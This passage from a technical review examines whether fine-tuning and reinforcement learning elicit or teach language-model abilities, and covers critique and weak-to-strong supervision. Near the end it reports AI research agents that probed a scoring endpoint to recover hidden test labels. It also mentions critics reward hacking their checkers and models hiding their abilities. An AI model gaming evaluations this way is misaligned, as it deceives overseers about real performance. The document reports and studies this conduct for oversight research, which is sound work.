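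The smaller models' results also point to a problem with EDL. Their loss on held-out solutions improved even where their reasoning scores didn't. They may have learned to predict the style of a reasoning model's writing without learning to reason. EDL measures loss, so it would count this as absorbed information. An evaluator therefore has to check that better prediction comes with better performance on the task.

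### Facts that a model half knows

Latent knowledge also makes facts quicker to learn. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied the codes that a medical or a biological catalogue assigns to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. These codes are hard to work out by reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for each code 50 times and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 terms from the medical catalogue, going through the data 20 times.

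The model's most likely answer was right for 2.8% of the terms before training and 72% afterwards. The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the latent facts and 11.4 to learn the others. A single pass was typically enough when at least a tenth of the 50 answers had been correct. By the end, the model had learned 98% of the latent facts and 70% of the others.

Well-known facts might be both latent and easy to learn, so the researchers controlled for how often the terms and codes appeared in medical papers and how many diseases the catalogue linked to each term. At a given stage of training, a latent fact was still about 2.6 times as likely as a non-latent one to be the next the model learned. The sampling test probably understates the difference, because the model has about a 60% chance of failing all 50 tries on a fact it gets right 1% of the time. The non-latent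 group must therefore have included some facts the model partly knew.

The biological catalogue provided a purer case of elicitation. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 of the catalogue's terms and tested it on 379 others that it had originally got wrong. During training, the model began to give the right code for 22 of those 379. The training data didn't contain these codes, so it is very unlikely to have taught them. The gains came mainly from about 40 terms the model had latent knowledge of, though it never gave the right code for at least 18 or so of those 40.

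Fine-tuning also disrupted some of what the model already knew. Of the 43 codes from this catalogue that it had known at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, and facts missing from the training data were much more vulnerable. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to bring out one ability may therefore weaken another, and should test the original model alongside the fine-tuned one. These results come from one model and one training set-up, and isolated facts differ from the skills a reviewer needs. Even so, they show how an example can work partly by strengthening an answer the model already gives occasionally.

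### Where the measure can mislead

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and the data. If the elicited model in the worked example were trained with a low learning rate, which makes each adjustment small, its losses might fall as slowly as the taught model's, while later passes through the data still brought its test loss down to 0.1. Its EDL would then be about 45 bits, even though it had the skill before training.

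Even a routine choice like batch size affects EDL. Developers usually update a model after a batch of examples, and each example is scored by the model's loss on it before the update. If the elicited model still needed two updates, but with ten examples in each, its EDL would be 11 bits instead of 1.1.

Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence meaningful because some procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same procedure when comparing models or tasks. That makes comparisons fairer but doesn't give a single correct figure for how latent an ability is.

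Evaluators also cannot solve the problem by searching all possible procedures for the lowest EDL. A procedure could respond to the first example by replacing the model's weights with those of a more capable model. The EDL in the worked example would then be less than 1 bit, because the procedure itself would have supplied the skill. EDL is informative only when it is measured with an ordinary training procedure that contains no knowledge of the task.

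Learning an output format can also look like learning a skill. Suppose a test accepts only answers that begin with "The answer is". A model that solves every problem but writes only the number would score zero, and one example could raise its score to perfect. This is elicitation, but only of following the format. The new phrase might initially take more bits to encode than the answer, so most of the information EDL measures could be about wording.

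Format learning can hide teaching too. Early examples may teach the model the format, after which EDL per example drops. It then rises again when later examples teach the skill. An evaluator who stopped before the rise would see only the drop, which normally indicates elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or familiarising the model with the format before measuring.

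Fine-tuning can have mixed effects. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions, deliberately pairing each with its correct answer but the worked solution to a different question. They trained only an adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter heavily, which discarded much of its detail, raised accuracy to 82.9%, about five points higher than before training. The mismatched solutions couldn't have shown the model how to solve the questions they accompanied. The gain over the original model may have come from learning how to present an answer, or from the correct final answers.

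David and colleagues also devised an alternative measure, based on the size of the update instead of the information in the labels. They compress the adapter as far as they can while keeping 90% of the improvement in test loss, and record the file size in bits per adapter parameter. On one mathematics dataset, the result was 0.41 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics. If the measure reflected how much mathematical skill a model lacked, the specialised model should have needed the smaller update.

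The result is consistent with EDL because the two measures are of different things. David and colleagues preserve a fraction of whatever improvement training produced, and that improvement may have little to do with missing skill. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the size of an update as a direct measure of teaching, and the same caution applies to the few-parameter results.

Donoway and colleagues report a related pattern in how much information small adapters can hold. Adapters begin to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when training elicits an existing ability, but only above about 1 bit per parameter when it teaches a new one. Nobody has yet explained these thresholds theoretically, so they are more useful for choosing an adapter's size than for proving that an ability was latent.

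A low average can also hide the learning that an overseer cares about most. If 1% of programs have a certain security flaw, and training cuts the model's loss on those programs by 1 bit each, the average improvement over all programs is only 0.01 bits. The EDL would be tiny even though the model may have learned to detect a serious flaw. Evaluators interested in rare flaws need a test set in which those flaws are common.

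Even a large, well-measured EDL does not show whether the model finds the flaws or only recognises features that tend to accompany them, and a discriminator's score has the same limitation. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to apply to reinforcement learning.

### A difference of degree

The codes in the fact-learning study show why there is no sharp line between eliciting and teaching. If a model already gives the right answer with probability p, getting it to give that answer reliably takes about log₂(1/p) bits, a number that rises smoothly as p falls. It takes 3.3 bits if the model is right 10% of the time, 10 bits if it is right once in a thousand tries, and 23 bits if it is equally likely to give any of ten million seven-digit numbers.

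Learning the format can be measured on the same scale. If all the codes begin with two zeros and the model learns this from other examples, only 100,000 candidates remain, and the information needed to identify the right one drops from 23 bits to 17. The model has learned something general about the catalogue but nothing about the particular term. The learning times that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured also varied by degree. Latent facts that the model rarely got right took 3.4 passes, between the two extremes.

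A further complication is that a model may have some parts of a skill and lack others. For example, it might know how a programming language handles memory and how to trace a loop, but not how a new software library behaves. Fine-tuning it to review programs that use the library would elicit the first two and teach the third. A single EDL figure for the whole task would combine the elicitation and the teaching. To separate them, an evaluator could measure EDL on programs that don't use the library and then on programs that do.

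The distinction between uncovering an ability and teaching one is useful even without an exact boundary, which overseers rarely need. They need to know whether bringing out an ability would take ten examples or 10,000, since far more people can manage the first. A fortyfold difference in the information a model absorbs is informative even if nobody can say at which bit teaching began. The method of elicitation also matters, because light training may bring out an ability that no prompt does. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The Elicitation Game* that models that hide what they can do be fine-tuned where possible.

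### What is missing for critique

No published study appears to have applied EDL to critique or error finding. The tasks in *Bits That Count* include science questions and multi-step reasoning, which draw on some of the same skills, but they don't require a model to find flaws in someone else's work. It is therefore unknown how much of CriticGPT's improvement over prompted ChatGPT came from skills it already had.

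Applying the measure to written critiques would be difficult because people can describe the same flaw in many ways, and the model could gain much more information about phrasing than about the flaw. Suppose a reference critique has 60 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the model's loss by half a bit per token, or 30 bits in total, because the model picks up the reviewers' phrasing. Identifying which line of a 200-line program contains the bug takes only about 7.6 bits if every line is equally likely.

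A more workable experiment would use programs with one planted bug each and take the bug's line number as the label. Researchers could fine-tune a model to predict the line number and measure EDL on that number alone. As a control, they could shuffle the line numbers among the programs. Any EDL that remained would reflect general habits, such as contractors tending to plant bugs near the end of a program. Researchers could also copy the pre-teaching experiments by first training some models on the relevant type of bug, then checking whether they needed fewer bits.

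Such an experiment would still leave out the explanation that a person needs in order to check the warning.

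## Reinforcement learning: new ability or better use of the old

Fine-tuning on worked answers trains a model to imitate them, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers the model writes itself. In RLHF the scores come from human judgements. For mathematics and programming they can come from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs a set of tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as the standard way to draw out long step-by-step reasoning, but says it works only on tasks with a reliable checker. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, it is not obvious where a new ability would come from.

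### From a checked answer to a changed model

One widely used version works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average and calculates an advantage, A = (reward − average) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
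4. It adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

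The reward comes only at the end of an answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. A pointless or mistaken step in a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Scoring every step would be more precise, but it requires a way to judge each step.

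Now suppose that all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage 0. The problem has no effect on what the model learns from rewards, however many times it comes up. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove this and give the chance that a group of G independent answers contains both a success and a failure, which is what the procedure needs:

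1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

where p is the chance that one answer is right. With eight answers, this is 99% when p is one half, 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. The training therefore has the least to learn from on the problems that are hardest for the model.

The model might still learn to solve such a problem by training on easier ones. That training changes the same weights, so a method learned there might carry over and raise p above zero. Cai and colleagues' proof covers only the signal from the problem itself, so experiments are needed to find out whether methods carry over.

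### The claim that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods mostly make a base model's successful answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, an effect researchers call sharpening. The paper was a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, and most later work on the question responds to it.

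One study compared models before and after training by their pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. One of its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, one try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
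| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model had a higher pass@k when k was small, but the base model's pass@k rose faster as k grew and usually overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries.

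A hypothetical example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first on 20% of tries and the second on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, because the model now always takes its usual approach, which doesn't solve the second problem. Average success on one try rises from 10.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries falls from about 96% to 50%.

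The argument from such curves to the sharpening claim runs as follows:

1. If training had added an ability, the trained model would solve some problems that the base model fails even with a large, fixed number of tries.
2. With 128 to 1,024 tries, the base model solves almost everything that the trained model solves, and more besides.
3. So training has added no ability and has only changed how often existing ones appear.

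These experiments provide good evidence for premise 2. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't and failed four that the base model solved. To test whether the trained model did worse only because its answers were less varied, Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of its sampling until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still did worse than the base model.

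The evidence that reinforcement learning reduces coverage is weaker than the evidence that it fails to increase it. After 150 steps, models trained with six different algorithms solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems when given 256 tries, compared with 69.1% for the base model, and half of them scored slightly above it. Coverage clearly declined only with further training.

Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, which teaches a model by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning. A distilled model clearly beat its base model at every k they plotted.

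### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Under Premise 2, every right answer counts as a success, including lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct.

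On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model under the ordinary count, but under the strict count the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have memorised because they came out after its training data ended. The difference was slight on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva.

Wen, Liu and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, because there was far too much for people to read. The model graded each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. Its grades could still have been biased toward the tidy style of a trained model, which would exaggerate the gap.

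Yue and colleagues had anticipated the worry about luck and read the reasoning for problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of tries. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such school mathematics problems and to five of six on AIME. Both samples are small, and six problems can't settle a dispute about AIME. Programming is better evidence, because the curves crossed there too and passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base model's success on AIME, but not the whole pattern.

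Wen, Liu and colleagues also have a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of a model's answers with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of an answer with sound reasoning is

(1 − q)(α − β) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the checker does not evaluate it. The theorem is still compatible with sharpening, because if q is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reward and the formula does not produce any.

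### Short training, long training and the starting point

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong in its most likely answer and the trained model got right. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once.

The result is less striking than it sounds, because the base model could already solve many of these problems some of the time. It succeeded on 23.5% of single tries on average, and solved 60% of the problems within four tries. A model can easily get a problem wrong in its most likely answer and right in a quarter of its other tries. The experiment supports the sharpening explanation for easy problems, but doesn't show what happens on problems the base model almost never solves.

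Much of the early gain in this study came from formatting answers correctly rather than from better mathematics. Training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside a special marker. In a short run on another small model, the share of answers that met both conditions rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that was correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Examples in the prompt could produce much of the same gain as training. In one comparison, they raised the base model's score on school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, while training without examples raised it to 76.0%. On harder problems, examples produced about a third of the gain.

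Longer training had a larger effect. In a separate run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest genuine gain in reasoning. The percentages fit a test of 120 questions, which would mean 13 more right answers. Format can't explain the gain, since answers counted in any format, but sharpening can. The scores are for single tries, and the study doesn't compare this run with the base model at large k, so the base model might have solved the 13 extra questions within 64 tries.

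The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to models partway through pretraining and raised their success on school mathematics, both with one try and with 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened abilities the model already had. The gain with 32 tries doesn't flatly contradict Yue and colleagues, who also trained base models directly in their mathematics experiments, because some of their curves crossed only after more than 32 tries.

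### A little help from a teacher

In a June 2026 study, Cai and colleagues started from the problems that give no signal. They let a model try each training problem up to 256 times, then selected some that it rarely solved and some that it never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times with each of five models of seven or eight billion parameters.

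The teacher's examples give the model its first success on a kind of problem, and reinforcement learning can then build on that success. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with changes ranging from −18 to +24.

Across the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved after 256 tries, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. With the new training, the models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must also have failed 38 that their base versions could solve.

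No model saw more than 103 teacher solutions in total, all for training problems, so the teacher didn't give the models the test answers. But the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone creates abilities, because teaching was the new element. The study also didn't include models trained on the teacher's examples without reinforcement learning afterwards, which would have shown how much each stage contributed.

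Some of the starting scores also look wrong. The two models from the newer Qwen3 family solved 15% and 20% of one problem set on a single try, while an older Qwen2.5 model solved 50%. Wen, Liu and colleagues trusted one of these Qwen3 models to judge mathematical reasoning. A limit on answer length or a mismatch in format could produce such low scores, and some of the "new" ability would then be ability the models already had but the test didn't measure. Without the two Qwen3 models, the average gain with 256 tries is still about 8.7 points, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

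### Solving more tasks, or the same tasks more reliably

An agent that uses tools can fail in ways that a model answering in one go can't. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first look up the film, read the director's name in the result, and then search for that name. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, an April 2026 study, asked whether sharpening is all that happens on tasks like this. They separate two effects of training:

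- Capability expansion means that the trained agent solves at least one task that the base agent can't solve with any number of tries.
- Efficiency improvement means that both can solve a task, but the trained agent does so more often on one try.

Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer 200 questions with a search tool, then tested the trained and base agents on 100 new questions that needed two searches in sequence. With 64 tries and up to five rounds of searching, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the base agent solved 77. On a single try, the trained agent solved 33.5% and the base agent 36.3%. The trained agent did better relative to the base agent as the number of tries grew, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

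Zhai and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. The difference of four comes from five questions gained and one lost, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 22% of the time. The split was also five to one on questions that needed two unrelated searches, where they had less reason to expect expansion. Sixty-four failures are also far from enough to show that the base agent would fail in "any number of tries", because an agent with a 2% chance of success per try would still fail all 64 on 27% of such questions. Taken literally, the definition is open to the earlier objection to unlimited sampling. The researchers' own explanation is that training shifted probability among strategies the base agent already had, which sounds a lot like sharpening.

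The comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. A third agent, fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent couldn't, and missed only one that the imitation-trained agent could solve. Imitation had reduced the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15. Demonstrations therefore don't always widen what a model can do, though they helped in Cai and colleagues' study.

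The distinction between new ability and better use of the old is less useful for long tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It would finish the whole task about once in a billion tries. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model finishes the task 21% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it now regularly completes a task that testers would almost certainly never have seen the base model complete.

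For the same reason, pass@k can't show how useful an ability is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about what a model can reach. If training raises a solution's frequency from one try in 256 to one in two, a person who has to check every try reads about two to find it instead of about 256. That makes the model a working tool for that person, even though the change is only seven bits, from 8 to 1, on the scale used earlier for facts that a model half knows, and so is closer to elicitation than to teaching.

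All of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and training runs that were short by the standards of leading companies. They are good evidence that brief training on mathematics mostly does sharpening, but they don't rule out that much longer training does more.

### Training a critic

Training a critic model by reinforcement learning also requires a reward, and a critic's claims are usually harder to check than the answer to a sum. One solution is to reward only the verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to judge whether a coding agent's work would pass its tests, using the test results as the answer key. Over 43,445 pieces of work, the model's verdict was right 78% of the time, and it caught 64% of the failures.

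A critique can easily reach the right verdict through unsound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues use β for the probability that unsound reasoning gives the right answer. β is about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, but may be close to zero for a three-digit answer. Suppose that one critique in ten reasons soundly and that sound reasoning always gives the right verdict. The average advantage of sound reasoning is then about 3.0 when β is close to zero, but only 0.9 when β is 0.5. In the second case, the reward still favours sound critiques, but much more weakly, and half of the unsound ones receive it too.

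Another approach is to reward a critique for its effect. *RefCritic* (2025) based part of the reward on whether a model's revised answer was better after reading the critique. The better of its two critics averaged 77 on a test of locating errors in mathematical solutions, although it was trained without labels for individual steps. This approach still requires a way to check the revised answer. If another model checks it, the critic may learn to exploit that model's weaknesses instead of finding flaws, a danger Pan and colleagues discuss as reward hacking.

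It is unknown whether such training gives critics new abilities. No published study appears to have trained a critic by reinforcement learning alone and compared it with its base model at large k, when both get many tries. *ReCrit* (2026) trained models to respond well to criticism and raised a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after a round of criticism from 38.2% to 51.5%, but it measured this on single tries. *Critique-RL* (2025) used many samples and found that one answer revised with its critic's help beat a majority vote over 12 answers from a model trained to solve the problems directly. This shows that the critic was useful, but does not show what the untrained critic could have found in many tries.

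The closest study is *CriticLean* (2025), which trained a critic to judge whether a mathematical problem keeps its meaning when translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With 32 tries, the trained critic was more accurate than the model it started from. Its training included both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the gain could come from either. Pass@k is also a poor measure for verdicts, because if one right verdict in 32 counts as a success, a coin toss succeeds almost every time. A model can score lower at 32 tries only if it repeats the same wrong verdict, and the starting model did tend to approve faulty translations. Training may have made it more likely to reject translations without making it better at finding faults.

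A fairer test would ask the critic for an input on which the program gives the wrong result, then run the program to check. Such an input is hard to guess, whereas 256 random guesses at the faulty line in a 200-line program would find it 72% of the time. Researchers could then plot pass@k for the critic before and after reinforcement learning, as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics. The test would cover only flaws that show up when a program runs, and only programs whose correct behaviour somebody has specified.

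The flaws that matter most to an overseer are likely to be those a critic almost never names, and reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from them. Cai and colleagues overcame this lack of signal by using a teacher able to solve the problems, but no teacher can write the first example of a flaw that no person or model has noticed.

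## Drawing out an ability when nobody can check the answers

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and overseers don't have one for many of the abilities they most want. If people could reliably label which of an agent's actions had hidden side effects, they would have little need for a model to warn them. People can still label the actions, but a model trained on those labels may learn to repeat their mistakes, like the human simulator in the vault example.

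Researchers have looked for ways to draw out abilities with less supervision. A person can question the model and judge its replies, a weak supervisor can provide imperfect labels, people can label only the easy cases, or the model can label everything itself.

### Questioning the model

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and two multiple-choice tests. One test used exam questions from many specialised subjects. The other asked about stories of about 5,000 words and gave people five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each test. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with the model, then a different 100 alone.

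| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the model alone by about 10 points on both tests. Compared with unaided people, the average person with the model scored 18 points higher on the exams and 28 points higher on the story questions. The largest gain over unaided people was 36 points, for a confidence-weighted vote on the story questions.

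These figures come from only four people per test. The researchers excluded one person from each group who, without help, had scored far above the others (84% and 89%) and beaten the model. Sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can provide, so the exclusions make sense, but they also removed the two people the model was least likely to help. With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by four points, so the lead over the model is probably real but its size is uncertain.

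Participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to expose inconsistencies. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. This helped them check answers they couldn't otherwise judge, but it works only when there is a text to search.

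Knowing when to trust the result was harder. The vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have shown them which tactics worked. This feedback probably didn't help them much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves, but real overseers wouldn't have it.

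### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Conversation takes a person's time on every question. It would be cheaper if people labelled some examples as well as they could and the model learned to do better than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this can happen, with a small model standing in for the people:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
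2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

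A student can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on if it can't predict which ones are wrong. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 30% of statements at random. The correct label is still the more common one for every kind of statement, so a student that always chose the more common label would make no mistakes. But if the mislabeled statements are all ones that involve long calculations, the student can learn that pattern and will reproduce the errors. In initial tests by Burns and colleagues, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which fits this explanation.

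The results varied a lot between tasks. On 22 language tests, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers then added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%, but no method worked on every task.

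When the supervisor was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tests by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

The experiment may also be easier than the problem it stands for. Human writing contains many human mistakes, so a model trained on it may imitate those more easily than a small model's mistakes. Its training text also shows people doing these tasks well, but has no examples of abilities that people lack.

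### Agents that search for better methods

By April 2026, AI agents had found much better methods, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. The student had four billion parameters and the supervisor half a billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

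One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older technique for finding a direction in a model's activations along which a claim and its opposite receive opposite scores. Without using correct labels, the method gives more weight to training examples on which this direction and the supervisor agree, then adjusts the student to make the same choice when the two replies swap places.

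The search for the method did use the correct labels, because agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got back a PGR that depended on those labels. They were therefore partly optimizing for the test. Some agents worked out the correct labels of the examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. In a mathematics task, an agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them.

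An overseer without labels cannot score candidate methods, so it has to use one that worked elsewhere. How well methods transfer therefore matters more than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was double the human baseline for code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. The researchers allowed new settings for each task, which an overseer would have to choose without labels. When they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, small enough to be noise. They tried only one method, and they suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely.

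Weak-to-strong training can therefore recover nearly all of a strong model's ability on some tasks, but nobody can yet predict which ones. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, so it again had a score to guide its search.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People may be able to label easy cases reliably even when they can't do the same for hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on the easy cases in the hope that it will also do well on the hard ones. For example, a programmer who can judge ten-line programs might use those judgments to train a model to review 10,000-line programs.

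Studies disagree about how well training on easy problems prepares a model for hard ones. In research from 2024, models fine-tuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models fine-tuned on hard data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured difficulty by model performance instead of human judgement, and found only limited transfer from easy to hard or from hard to easy. But in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances, such as three-step plans, improved results on harder ones, such as five-step plans, for every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning generalized best.

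Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what makes the problems hard. A five-step plan needs more of the same skill as a three-step plan, but a problem that models find hard may need a skill that the easy problems never exercise, and training on the easy ones can't draw out that skill. Finding subtle security flaws could be hard in either way, and an overseer who can't find them has little way of knowing which.

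### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a base model and a collection of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct". It searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fits together best according to the model. Each set of labels gets a score:

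U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. Labels contradict each other when they break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. The number α sets how much predictability counts.

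The researchers illustrate the score with four claims:

- A: lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests.

If only B and D are labelled true, each label is easy to predict from the others, because one idea explains them all. Suppose the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9. With α = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the score is about −0.6. Labelling only B and C true also avoids contradiction, but no single idea fits both, so the model might give each label a probability of 0.3, for a score of −6.9. Labelling all four true is the most predictable choice, since every label is the same. At a probability of 0.95 each, the predictability term is −0.3, but the two contradictions lower the score to −2.3,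 so labelling only B and D true scores highest of the three.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and gives it the label the model considers likeliest given the rest.
3. It resolves any contradiction by comparing the consistent options and choosing the one with the highest score, even if this overturns an earlier label.
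4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on, which lets it escape from early mistakes.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table compares models fine-tuned on these labels with models fine-tuned on labels from outside, and with CCS.

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
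|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rater per pair) | 53.0% |
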